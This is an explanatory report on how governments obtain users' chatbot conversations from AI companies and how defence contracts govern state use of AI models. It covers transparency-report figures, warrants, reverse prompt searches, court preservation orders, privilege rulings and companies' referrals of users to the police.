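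Google's surveillance clause is weaker than OpenAI's. It describes the system as one that "is not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, but lawyers normally write "shall not" to forbid something. In press accounts, the qualifier "without appropriate human oversight and control" is also attached to a phrase covering both surveillance and autonomous weapons. If it applies to both, the contract would allow mass surveillance that a person supervises.

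Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* cites an anonymous source who said that Google can't veto how the government uses its models. According to Tom's Hardware, Google must also help adjust the models' safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it keeps full control of its own safety settings and filters.

Meta was not among the eight companies in the May announcement. Its Llama licence bans military use and espionage, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. It later extended the exception to allied governments. Agencies can download Llama and run it on their own computers, so Meta has no practical way to see how they use it.

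Microsoft is the best example of a technology company withdrawing services over surveillance. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the NSA, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. An earlier Microsoft review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people. After the report, the company conducted another review, and in September it cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Its president, Brad Smith, said that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians anywhere in the world.

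That principle protects people whatever their nationality, unlike OpenAI's clauses. Microsoft enforced it by checking its own business records, without reading the customer's files. A cloud company can therefore detect some misuse from billing and storage data alone. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had exposed the project, and against a foreign customer with far less power over it than the Pentagon has. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first story, before Microsoft cut it off.

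## How often do governments ask AI companies for user data?

So far, governments have made few formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for users' data. OpenAI received 794 in the first half of 2026, when several hundred million people were using ChatGPT every week, and Anthropic received 22 in the second half of 2025. But OpenAI's total was more than 20 times its total two years earlier, and the published counts don't include several other ways that chats reach governments.

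### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI publishes a short transparency report for each half-year. It counts content requests, usually search warrants for users' conversations, separately from non-content requests for account details. OpenAI received 37 requests of all kinds in the first half of 2024, 71 in the second half of 2024, and 309 in the second half of 2025. The table doesn't include the first half of 2025.

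| Period | Type of request | Received | Answered with data | Accounts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | Non-content | 29 | 18 (62%) | 49 |
| | Content | 8 | 6 (75%) | 11 |
| | Emergency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | Non-content | 57 | 43 (75%) | 114 |
| | Content | 13 | 10 (77%) | 17 |
| | Emergency | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | Non-content | 224 | 146 (65%) | 307 |
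| | Content | 75 | 62 (83%) | 84 |
| | Emergency | 10 | 1 (10%) | 1 |
| January–June 2026 | Non-content | 620 | – | – |
| | Content | 146 | – | – |
| | Emergency | 28 | – | – |

The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, which lists how many requests the company received but not how many it answered. If OpenAI disclosed data at the same rates as in the previous half-year, it did so for about 400 of the non-content requests and 120 of the content requests. These numbers are a guess, because agencies new to chatbots may send more faulty demands.

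Few people have had their conversations disclosed this way. OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts in that half-year, or roughly one for every 9.5 million of ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered about 800 million in late 2025. The 62 content requests it answered covered only those 84 accounts in total, so if OpenAI counted correctly, it can't have answered an ordinary police demand for the chats of thousands of people.

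The emergency figures are the best evidence of restraint by companies, because the law lets them refuse these requests. OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of ten emergency requests in late 2025. It doesn't explain why it disclosed nothing for the other nine, some of which may have been fraudulent. In 2021, hackers posing as police used fake emergency requests to get user data from Apple and Meta.

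### Why requests have grown

Growth in the number of users explains most of the earlier increase. OpenAI received 4.4 times as many requests in the second half of 2025 as in the same period of 2024. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled in the year to August 2025, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025).

User growth can't explain the next rise, when requests grew another 2.6-fold in six months. To keep pace, ChatGPT would have needed about two billion weekly users by mid-2026, which it almost certainly didn't have. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies government access to data, wrote *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (2025) when *Forbes* reported the first known federal search warrant for ChatGPT data in October 2025. She predicted that other agencies would follow once they learned that OpenAI held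 useful data and complied with valid demands. The timing fits her prediction, though OpenAI doesn't publish which agencies sent the new requests or why.

Some of the growth may also come from OpenAI's own reports to the authorities. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to police. OpenAI sent the center 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 for every government request OpenAI received. A detective who gets one of these reports may send OpenAI a subpoena to learn who owns the account and a warrant for the chats. OpenAI also contacts police directly about some users, and made over 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

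Requests to AI companies could grow much further. Meta received 374,516 government requests in the first half of 2025, according to the data site Voronoi. About 3.5 billion people used Meta's apps each day, so that is roughly 107 requests per million users. OpenAI received about 0.4 per million in the second half of that year. Part of this gap will probably last, since people use Facebook and WhatsApp to contact victims and accomplices, and an investigator may want the records of everyone involved. But police have had two decades to get used to asking Facebook for data, and only a few years to get used to asking chatbot companies.

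### How Anthropic compares

Not counting any secret national security demands, Anthropic received no government requests for user data in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it provided data for both of the 2 content requests it received and for 7 of the 20 non-content requests. These were still the newest figures on Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) page when it was updated in July 2026.

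Anthropic answered 7 of 20 non-content requests (35 per cent), compared with OpenAI's 65 per cent in the same months. At OpenAI's rate, Anthropic would have answered about 13. If each request had an independent 65 per cent chance of being answered, there would be a less than 1 per cent chance of 7 or fewer answers. But requests often aren't independent, so the gap could still be due to chance. For example, one police force might have sent eight subpoenas with the same mistake, and Anthropic would have rejected them all.

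A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a company resists governments, either. Anthropic, for example, might have answered only 7 requests because the other 13 were about people who had never used Claude. Neither company separates requests it rejected from those for which it found no data. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* does separate them. Of 27,412 requests about consumers in the second half of 2025, Microsoft rejected 20.6 per cent and found no data for another 13 per cent.

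The number of requests is hard to compare too, because Anthropic has far fewer individual users than OpenAI and sells much of its service to businesses. Anthropic encourages agencies to request a business customer's data directly from that customer, and requests made that way may not appear in Anthropic's count. Microsoft, which also redirects agencies, received only 190 requests about large business customers. A company that sells mainly to businesses could therefore receive very few requests even if agencies were quite interested in its users.

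The two companies also count accounts differently. Anthropic's figures of 8 accounts for content and 55 for non-content seem to cover every account that agencies asked about, while OpenAI counts only accounts whose data it disclosed.

### What the counts leave out

Anthropic's report also counts preservation requests, which ask a company to keep a copy of someone's data while investigators seek a warrant or subpoena. Anthropic received seven, covering 29 accounts. OpenAI says it will keep the data for 90 days and extend that once on request, but it doesn't publish how often agencies ask. No judge has to approve a preservation request. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) points out that deleting a chat may not erase every copy, because the company may have already saved one for the police.

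Police can also get chat logs without asking the company. A *Washington Post* review of court cases, republished by the Daily Herald, found that chatbot transcripts often came from searches of users' devices. In one case, a man in Missouri let an officer search his phone without a warrant. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures don't include such searches, so the number of criminal cases that use chat logs may be much higher than the number of content requests.

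The counts also exclude private lawsuits, which OpenAI handles through a separate process (OpenAI, 2026). In December 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to give 20 million conversations to a newspaper's lawyers in a copyright case, far more than it has disclosed in response to ordinary government requests. The conversations did not go to the government, but the order shows that a single demand could in principle cover the conversations of millions of people.

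Even an accurate count of requests would show little about how much each disclosure revealed. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion held by the Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies, civil society organisations and academics. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the group that AI companies may keep conversation histories and the facts they infer about users. A company whose AI agent can use someone's email and browser may also hold private messages, screenshots and passwords. What governments can obtain depends on whether the company keeps this material and can link it to a particular user. One warrant for a heavy user's account in 2026 could therefore reveal far more than several warrants did in 2024.

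### Why national security figures come in ranges

These counts also exclude national security process, the secret demands that US agencies make under FISA or by national security letter. The law lets companies report these demands only in ranges, and companies that want narrower ranges must combine different kinds of demand or wait longer to publish. Microsoft reports FISA orders and national security letters separately, in ranges of 500. OpenAI combines all these demands and uses ranges of 250. Anthropic uses ranges of 100, but reports only once a year and with a year's delay.

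OpenAI reported a range of 0–249 demands affecting 0–249 accounts for the second half of 2025. Anthropic reported 0–99 for both in 2024. Readers can't tell from these ranges whether the companies received any demands. If OpenAI received none in one half-year and 240 in the next, it would publish the same range both times.

National security demands affected no more than 249 OpenAI accounts in those six months, while Section 702 alone had about 350,000 targets that year. If OpenAI's figure is right, US agencies were not using these demands to collect ChatGPT conversations on a large scale. Microsoft reported fewer than 500 FISA orders for content in the first half of 2025, but these affected between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts. A single order can cover many accounts, so the number of accounts matters more than the number of orders. Microsoft's account figure overstates the number of people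 affected, because it counts each of a person's accounts separately.

Companies don't always have to use a range. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, reported "None" for every half-year from 2020 to June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could presumably have done the same if they had received no demands, so their use of ranges is weak evidence that they received some. But a cautious lawyer might recommend a range from the start, because a company that stops writing "None" reveals that it has received its first demand. OpenAI's report for the second half of 2024 didn't mention national security. The company may have added the range later because it had begun to receive national security demands, or because it had adopted the standard wording.

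Anthropic's reporting delay makes its figures less useful for current disputes. The company can't publish a range for 2026, the year it fought the Pentagon in court, until about the start of 2028.

### What the companies promise

The companies' written policies are fairly similar, but some require a warrant more clearly than others, and the companies promise different responses to bad demands for user data.

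OpenAI (2026) has the clearest rule among the AI labs on disclosing user content. Its US company gives conversations to American law enforcement only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent", except in emergencies. Each demand must identify the account unambiguously and specify a time period. An Irish subsidiary serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and it requires Irish authorities to get a judge's order. Governments elsewhere usually have to go through diplomatic channels, though OpenAI may answer a foreign demand directly if it would bind a local company and is consistent with human rights standards.

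*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that OpenAI had little choice about the warrant rule, which has been standard since the *Warshak* decision, but that it still matters that the company adopted the rule early and told the police about it. By contrast, xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", and doesn't make clear that a subpoena is not enough for conversations. The FBI did get a warrant in a known case involving xAI's chatbot, Grok, so the vague wording may not have changed what happens in practice. EFF has made a milder version of this complaint about Anthropic, saying the company could be more precise about requiring a warrant.

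OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to tell users about a demand for their data unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. OpenAI says it will normally do so before disclosing anything, which gives the user time to contest the demand in court. It also makes an exception when a warning would be counterproductive, such as when the account has been hacked. Gag orders often prevent companies from notifying users while an investigation is under way. Microsoft received secrecy orders with 32 per cent of its US demands in the second half of 2025, and federal agencies were responsible for about four in five of those orders. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish a comparable figure.

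Anthropic says it will challenge or reject demands that are "overly broad, vague, or otherwise legally deficient". OpenAI's policy sets conditions for a valid demand but doesn't promise to challenge doubtful ones in court or to contest gag orders. In the copyright case, OpenAI publicly resisted a demand from the *New York Times* for users' conversations, which suggests that it is willing to fight. But the newspaper was suing OpenAI, which gave the company its own reasons to resist. Its response to a Justice Department demand for a suspected criminal's data would be a better test.

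Microsoft goes further than the AI labs on court challenges, saying it has successfully contested national security demands and secrecy orders. Some companies also address the fear that agencies might get data just by asking. OpenAI says it will disclose users' data to a government only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency, and Microsoft says it would refuse to hand over personal data voluntarily under Executive Order 12333, which covers much intelligence collection abroad. Outsiders have few ways to check whether any company keeps these promises.

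### What other companies publish

The largest technology companies have published counts of government requests for user data for more than a decade and give more detail than the AI labs, but their reports are less useful for learning about chatbots.

| Company | What it publishes | Chatbot requests counted separately? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Half-yearly totals, with no breakdown by country | No split by product, but most users are on ChatGPT |
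| Anthropic | Half-yearly totals, with no breakdown by country | No split by product, but nearly all the data concerns Claude |
| Google | Half-yearly totals by country and type of demand | No figure for Gemini |
| Meta | Half-yearly totals by country | No figure for Meta AI |
| Microsoft | Half-yearly totals and outcomes | No figure for Copilot |
| xAI | No known counts for Grok | – |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | No known counts | – |

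Google says its global report covers every category of request except US national security demands, so the total should include warrants for Gemini chats, but readers can't tell how many there are. Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* page describes the data it may disclose from Gmail, YouTube, Google Voice and Blogger, and doesn't mention Gemini. Google could probably add a separate Gemini figure without much difficulty, because it already splits requests about large business customers by product, according to *Google User Data Requests*, an outside guide to the company's published data.

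Google's definitions could also obscure reverse prompt searches, in which investigators ask a company to identify whoever typed a given prompt. Google sometimes leaves accounts out of its total when a demand describes them by "other criteria" instead of naming them. If police asked who had typed a certain question into Gemini and Google identified 5,000 people, Google might report one more request and no more accounts. EFF wants chatbot companies to publish the number of such bulk demands separately, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does.

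Meta's *Government Requests for User Data* page says the company reviews every request and may reject those that are too broad. Meta supplied at least some data in about 79 per cent of cases in the first half of 2025. Microsoft did so in 66 per cent of consumer cases in the second half, and OpenAI in 68 per cent of all its cases. These rates are similar, but Microsoft disclosed content in only about 8 per cent of the consumer cases where it supplied anything, compared with 30 per cent for OpenAI. Investigators seem more likely to want the conversations when they go to a chatbot company.

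Chinese law requires companies to assist intelligence work. DeepSeek stores its users' data in China and says in its privacy policy that it may share data with the authorities. None of the leading Chinese labs seems to publish how often the state asks for users' data, but that doesn't mean requests are rare.

### Asking the governments instead

Meta's Oversight Board tried to get the information from governments in 2026 by sending freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. None of them supplied what it wanted, according to *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026), an article by a board member. Meta created and funds the board, but Asare-Kyei writes that the company had no role in this research.

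The board asked whether the agencies had tried to obtain users' prompts or the chatbots' replies. It also asked whether they had pressed companies to change what their chatbots say, and on what legal basis. The answers varied:

| Reply | Agencies |
|---|---|
| No such information, or no relevant policy | All six in Brazil, the one in Germany, three of four in India, and the UK's Home Office and Ofcom |
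| Refused to confirm or deny holding most of the information | London's Metropolitan Police |
| Refused, citing commercial confidentiality and trade secrets | India's Election Commission |
| Refused because of the cost, then ignored a narrower request | The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| No formal reply | South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies |

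Asare-Kyei describes all the requests as declined, which is somewhat misleading. Twelve agencies replied that they had no such information or policy, and that may be true. Most of the 16 are ministries, regulators or other bodies that don't investigate crimes, so they would have little reason to ask for a user's chats. The replies from the two police forces are more relevant. Brazil's Federal Police was among the twelve, but it could give that answer even if detectives had sent demands to OpenAI, as long as nobody had collected the figures centrally. The Metropolitan Police said it had no relevant policy and declined to answer the other questions, citing national security and ongoing investigations. Police forces often refuse on these grounds whether or not they hold any relevant information.

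OpenAI and Anthropic could fill part of this gap by listing requests by country, as Google and Meta do. The public could then see whether British police had asked for ChatGPT conversations, even if the police wouldn't say.

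## What do known cases show about access to chatbot conversations?

In the known criminal cases, investigators who obtained someone's chatbot conversations were already looking for a particular person, found the chats on a device, or heard about them from the AI company. No public case involves a demand for information about everyone who asked a chatbot about some subject. The largest known disclosure of chatbot conversations came from a copyright lawsuit.

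### What a chatbot company holds

A chatbot company may keep long exchanges in which people explain a problem, answer follow-up questions and upload documents, while a search engine mostly keeps short queries. Abdalla notes that people sometimes tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine. Pfefferkorn adds that a model is more useful the more it can remember, but a longer memory also gives police a fuller record.

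Suppose a woman who is planning to leave a violent husband asks a chatbot for help. The company might then hold several kinds of data about her:

| Data | In this example | What decides whether police can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Her questions about shelters, and the answers | Whether she deleted the chat, and whether the company has finished erasing it |
| Files | A bank statement she uploaded | Usually the same as for the chat |
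| Memories | A note that she plans to move out in June | Whether she also deleted the note, which can outlast the chat |
| Inferences | An estimate of her age or where she lives | Whether the company stores its guesses |
| Agent data | Emails to her sister, screenshots of a booking site, a password | Whether the company keeps copies after the task ends |
| Account details | Her email address, phone number and payment card | Whether she gave them; a subpoena is usually enough |

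Companies already make such inferences. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI estimates from people's behaviour whether they are under 18, and keeps updating the estimate. Account details also reveal more than they used to. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number* (Cox, 2026) reports that advertisers can target individual ChatGPT users by email address, phone number or a code that identifies their phone. If OpenAI can match an advertiser's list of phone numbers to accounts, it could presumably do the same with a number from the police. But OpenAI told civil litigants in April that it may be unable to find an account from a phone number alone, perhaps because many users never gave one.

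AI agents could have the largest effect on what police can obtain from AI companies. An agent that searches someone's inbox for an invoice also processes messages from people who have never used the chatbot. If the AI company keeps copies of those emails for a month, police with a warrant could read them without going to the email provider, but they will get none from the company if it deletes its copies when the task ends and the warrant arrives the next day. Companies have reasons to keep such data, including personalisation and safety checks.

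Contractors, as well as police, may read chats. OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies in real conversations, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. The contractors don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes suggests where the person lives. OpenAI first filters out personal information, but admits that the filter can miss some. Anthropic says it uses human review for users who have opted in, and removes account identifiers first.

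### The ChatGPT warrant in Maine

Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, had been trying since 2019 to identify someone who ran or moderated at least 15 dark web forums, according to Heise's *Precedent*. The forums included child sexual abuse material. While talking with an undercover agent, the administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. One prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, according to Cyber Security News' *DHS Asks OpenAI To Share Information on ChatGPT Prompts Used By Users*.

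DHS agents obtained a warrant for the account behind certain ChatGPT prompts, as Brewster (2025) reported in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* after a court in Maine unsealed it. The prompts seem to have had nothing to do with the alleged crimes, as Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* points out, but they were useful to the agents because OpenAI could search for them. The agents asked for the user's other conversations, the names and addresses linked to the account, and payment data. OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet, but its contents are not public.

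The government has since arrested a suspect. Abdalla writes that the request helped solve the case, but it is hard to tell how much, because the administrator had also told the agent a lot about his life.

This was a reverse prompt search, since the agents had the prompts but not the user's name. Pfefferkorn thought the agents had used the method properly. They had ample evidence connecting this ChatGPT user with the forums, and they asked only for the account that had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy replies. Many people might ask about Sherlock Holmes and Q, but a chatbot's wording is partly random, so two users would almost never get the same reply several hundred words long. An innocent person was therefore very unlikely to match.

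She was more worried about future requests. If OpenAI can identify one account from a piece of text, it can probably also list every account that entered a more common prompt. She wondered whether prosecutors would look for a judge willing to sign a broader warrant, and whether OpenAI would fight a warrant aimed at protesters or people seeking an abortion.

### Asking for everyone who asked

EFF gives "how to get abortion pills" as an example of a sensitive prompt. Suppose a prosecutor in a state that bans abortion demands the name of everyone there who asked ChatGPT this question last year. If the state has five million users and one in 2,000 asked, the list would contain 2,500 people. It might include a nurse, a student writing an essay and the father of a pregnant teenager. Asking the question is not a crime, and the prosecutor would have had no prior reason to suspect any of them.

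This prosecutor would be using a topic to find suspects, unlike the Maine agents, who already had a suspect and were looking for his account. Interest in a lawful topic falls far short of probable cause.

Supporters of reverse searches can point to crimes that police might not have solved without them. In 2020 an arson attack in Denver killed five members of a family, and police had no suspects until Google identified accounts that had searched for the address. In 2023 Colorado's Supreme Court let prosecutors use the evidence, mainly because the police had acted in good faith. The list of accounts was short because few people had reason to search for that house in the days before the fire. But Pfefferkorn notes that a reverse search for an address can also turn up party guests, taxi drivers and pizza couriers.

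It would be harder to list everyone interested in a subject from chats than from search queries, because people phrase their questions in so many ways. One woman might ask how to get the pills, and another might spend ten messages describing a missed period. But OpenAI already uses software, including reasoning models, to look for signs of violence in conversations, and similar software with a different instruction could probably find both women. The company would then be running for the prosecutor the kind of search that Schneier feared intelligence agencies would run themselves.

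OpenAI's rules seem to exclude such a demand, since they require governments to "unambiguously identify" the account or accounts they want. But a company's policy can't override a court order, so the protection depends on whether OpenAI would contest a broad warrant and whether a judge would agree with OpenAI.

The law on reverse searches is unsettled. Paul Ohm, a law professor whom Pfefferkorn cites, argues that the Stored Communications Act probably doesn't authorise them and that they probably violate the Fourth Amendment. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on a geofence warrant, which demands a list of phones that were near a place at a certain time. In *reverse warrant*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Cushing calls the ruling a limited win for the Fourth Amendment. Pfefferkorn predicted before the ruling that it wouldn't settle the matter for chatbots, because many lower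 courts had read the Court's 2018 *Carpenter* decision narrowly.

Geofence warrants also show how fast a method can spread. Once Google began complying, these warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

### The order that stopped OpenAI deleting chats

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete. The *New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. Willison explains in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and the outputs that business customers received through OpenAI's programming interface, which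 the company normally kept for 30 days.

OpenAI objected that this would violate its users' privacy. *The Surveillance State*, an essay on a law firm's website, reports that Wang replied in a footnote that her order was not a mass surveillance programme, because courts are not law enforcement agencies. She was right that the order gave the government no conversations, but it created a large archive of chats that people thought they had deleted. A detective with a warrant for one user's account that summer might have obtained messages that would normally have been gone, though there is no public evidence that this happened.

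The obligation to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to hold the data it had already saved and keep preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers the 20 million conversations mentioned in the previous section, and in December she refused to reconsider. She found that OpenAI had not explained how its users' privacy was at risk, given a court order restricting what the lawyers could do with the logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that the logs were to be anonymised. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified the users, and that anonymisation would not keep the chats private.

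Techdirt's doubt about anonymisation is reasonable. Lermen and colleagues identified several scientists from interviews with the names removed, and chats are often more personal. But a leak seems a greater danger than the lawyers themselves, who wanted to find copied newspaper articles and would risk punishment if they tried to unmask users.

A company can honestly promise to delete chats, as OpenAI did, and still have to keep them if a court orders it to. In this case, the users weren't even involved in the dispute. OpenAI said the order didn't affect businesses whose contracts provided for no retention. Those customers were better protected than people who pressed "delete", because OpenAI had never stored their conversations.

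### Chat logs in court

The *Washington Post* review found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected*. The number is probably higher, since much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public. Some of the cases are civil. In one, a teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over harm to his mental health, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, which included a question about what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement.

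In criminal cases, chats can show what someone planned or tried to hide. Roth and Wexler report in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that a suspect in recent killings in Florida asked ChatGPT how best to conceal the crime. The FBI used a warrant to seek a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. Pfefferkorn notes that the agents already knew whose account they wanted, so the warrant was not a reverse search.

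US investigators seem to accept that they need a warrant to get chats from a company. The Maine application cited the Stored Communications Act, which suggests the agents regarded prompts and replies as the contents of communications. Pfefferkorn agrees with that reading. Courts have long treated what people type into a website as a communication, even though a computer is at the other end. But she admits the agent may have copied the wording from an old application for someone's email.

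In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected a defendant's chats with Claude from prosecutors. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between clients and lawyers, and the work-product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit. The defendant had asked Claude legal questions and said he had meant to share the exchanges with his lawyer. Federal agents found them when they searched his computer. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the conversations were not confidential, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy reserved the right to disclose users' data to the authorities.

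A magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result that month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case. He refused to make a plaintiff who had no lawyer hand over her ChatGPT material. He treated the chatbot as a tool and her use of it as her own preparation for the case.

Roth and Wexler argue that *Heppner* was wrong on both privilege and work product. Privilege already covers some conversations with people who aren't lawyers, if the client needs their help to get legal advice. For example, a client who speaks only Farsi can use an interpreter without losing privilege, whether the client or the lawyer chose the interpreter. They would let a defendant try to show that he needed a chatbot in the same way, perhaps to organise his account before meeting an overworked public defender. They also point out that the federal work-product rules cover material the parties write themselves.

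Their argument seems strong for someone preparing to see a lawyer but weaker, as they concede, for someone who wants a second opinion from Claude afterwards. Confidentiality is harder to establish when the company reserves the right to share chats. But lawyers routinely use email and research services whose owners could also disclose the lawyers' data, and courts don't usually treat that as giving up the privilege.

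In *United States v. Kim*, the government served a warrant on OpenAI for the defendant's ChatGPT prompts. In June 2026, his lawyers asked the court to quash it, arguing that the prompts were connected with his communications with them. Kim evidently learned of the warrant in time to object, but a user might not if a gag order bars the AI company from disclosing the request.

Even if Roth and Wexler won completely, the protection would cover only legal matters. A licensed therapist could usually refuse to repeat in court what a patient said about an affair or an addiction, but someone who tells a chatbot the same thing has no comparable protection. Sam Altman has suggested an "AI privilege" that would treat such conversations more like those with a doctor or lawyer. OpenAI would benefit, because people would probably tell ChatGPT more.

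### When the company calls the police

Companies sometimes disclose conversations that nobody has demanded. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* described OpenAI's earlier rule, under which software flagged users who seemed to be planning to harm others and human reviewers could report an imminent threat to the police.

That rule failed in Canada. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged an account, and the company banned it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later told the Canadian government in a letter that reviewers didn't tell the police because they found no "credible and imminent planning". On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then five children and a teacher at a school. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered she had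 opened a second account.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria some months earlier, after consulting mental health and law enforcement experts. Under the new criteria, reviewers could refer someone who hadn't mentioned a target, a weapon or a time, and would have referred the banned account. After the shooting, OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and regular reviews of the thresholds its software uses. Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The family of an injured girl is suing OpenAI for negligence.

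OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published a few days after the apology, describes the current process. Software scans conversations for signs of violence, trained staff read what it flags in context, and a smaller number of cases get a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

OpenAI's 200-plus referrals in the third quarter of 2026 exceed the 146 content requests it received from governments in the whole first half of the year. OpenAI may therefore now report users' conversations to police more often than police ask for them. Rijo points out that the company gave no baseline for the 200, so outsiders can't tell how much the new criteria increased the number. OpenAI has promised a report on violence prevention in early 2027.

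Anthropic also reports users to the police. In October 2026 police in Florida arrested Carli Heller for allegedly telling Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software had flagged her chats, and an employee judged the threat credible, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) reports that she later mentioned getting a new gun. Anthropic had also reported a user in San Francisco who allegedly threatened its chief executive. The commentator Markus Brinsa complains in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that the company has published no threshold for either decision.

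Anthropic's written policies allow disclosure in more situations than these cases involved. The company tells users that it answers government requests only with valid legal process or in an emergency. But its privacy policy effective from July 2026 allows disclosure whenever the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, address illegal activity, enforce its terms or comply with the law. *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents this as an alarming change. The change seems less new than the post suggests, because ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, had said in May that the earlier policy already let Anthropic disclose chats on its own judgement.

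The Stored Communications Act limits what a company may disclose under such a policy, and its emergency exception doesn't cover everything a company might find suspicious. The Act also allows disclosure when a user consents. Anthropic might argue that people consent by accepting its policy, but a judge could well reject that because few of them read it. Disclosures under OpenAI's looser criteria could be hard to justify as emergencies, because an emergency is harder to show when a user has said less about a target or a time.

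### Is referral worth the cost?

The case for referral is strongest when the police can check the threat against evidence outside the chat. OpenAI contacted the FBI about Darren Zhou, a Florida man who had repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to harm a former girlfriend. Police identified the woman and found that he had been sending her anonymous messages, TechSpot reports. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years of probation. Because Zhou really was stalking her, it would be hard to defend a company that read his plans and didn't report them.

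The Heller case is more troubling. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude like a diary, and she apparently didn't know that Anthropic's staff could read what she wrote. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, although only people at Anthropic are known to have read it before the police did. She may have been dangerous, and the reported mention of a new gun was a good reason to act. But people also write violent things to work through anger, and someone who expects a police visit may stop telling anyone about their anger, including a chatbot that might have calmed them down.

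Nobody has published the figures needed to weigh these cases against each other. Real attackers are extremely rare among hundreds of millions of users, so AI companies face the same false-alarm problem as intelligence agencies. Human review reduces mistakes, but reviewers missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter. A company that fears another negligence suit has an incentive to report doubtful cases, because the public will hear about an attacker it failed to report but probably not about an innocent person the police questioned at home.

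Referral also gives the police information that they couldn't lawfully have collected in the same way. No judge would approve a warrant to scan every ChatGPT user's conversations for signs of violence. OpenAI can legally do this because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. If officials required the scanning, or directed it closely enough, an American court might treat the company as the government's agent and apply the Fourth Amendment. The Canadian ministers who met OpenAI after the shooting asked for direct police contacts and got them, but the company still decides which users to report.

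## Which safeguards would limit state use and state access?

No single safeguard would limit both what user data governments get from AI companies and how they use the companies' models. Encryption can keep a chat from the police, for example, but it doesn't stop an agency from using a model to analyze location records it has bought. Readers can compare proposals by what each one blocks and misses, who would enforce it and what trade-offs it would involve.

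### Deleting conversations sooner

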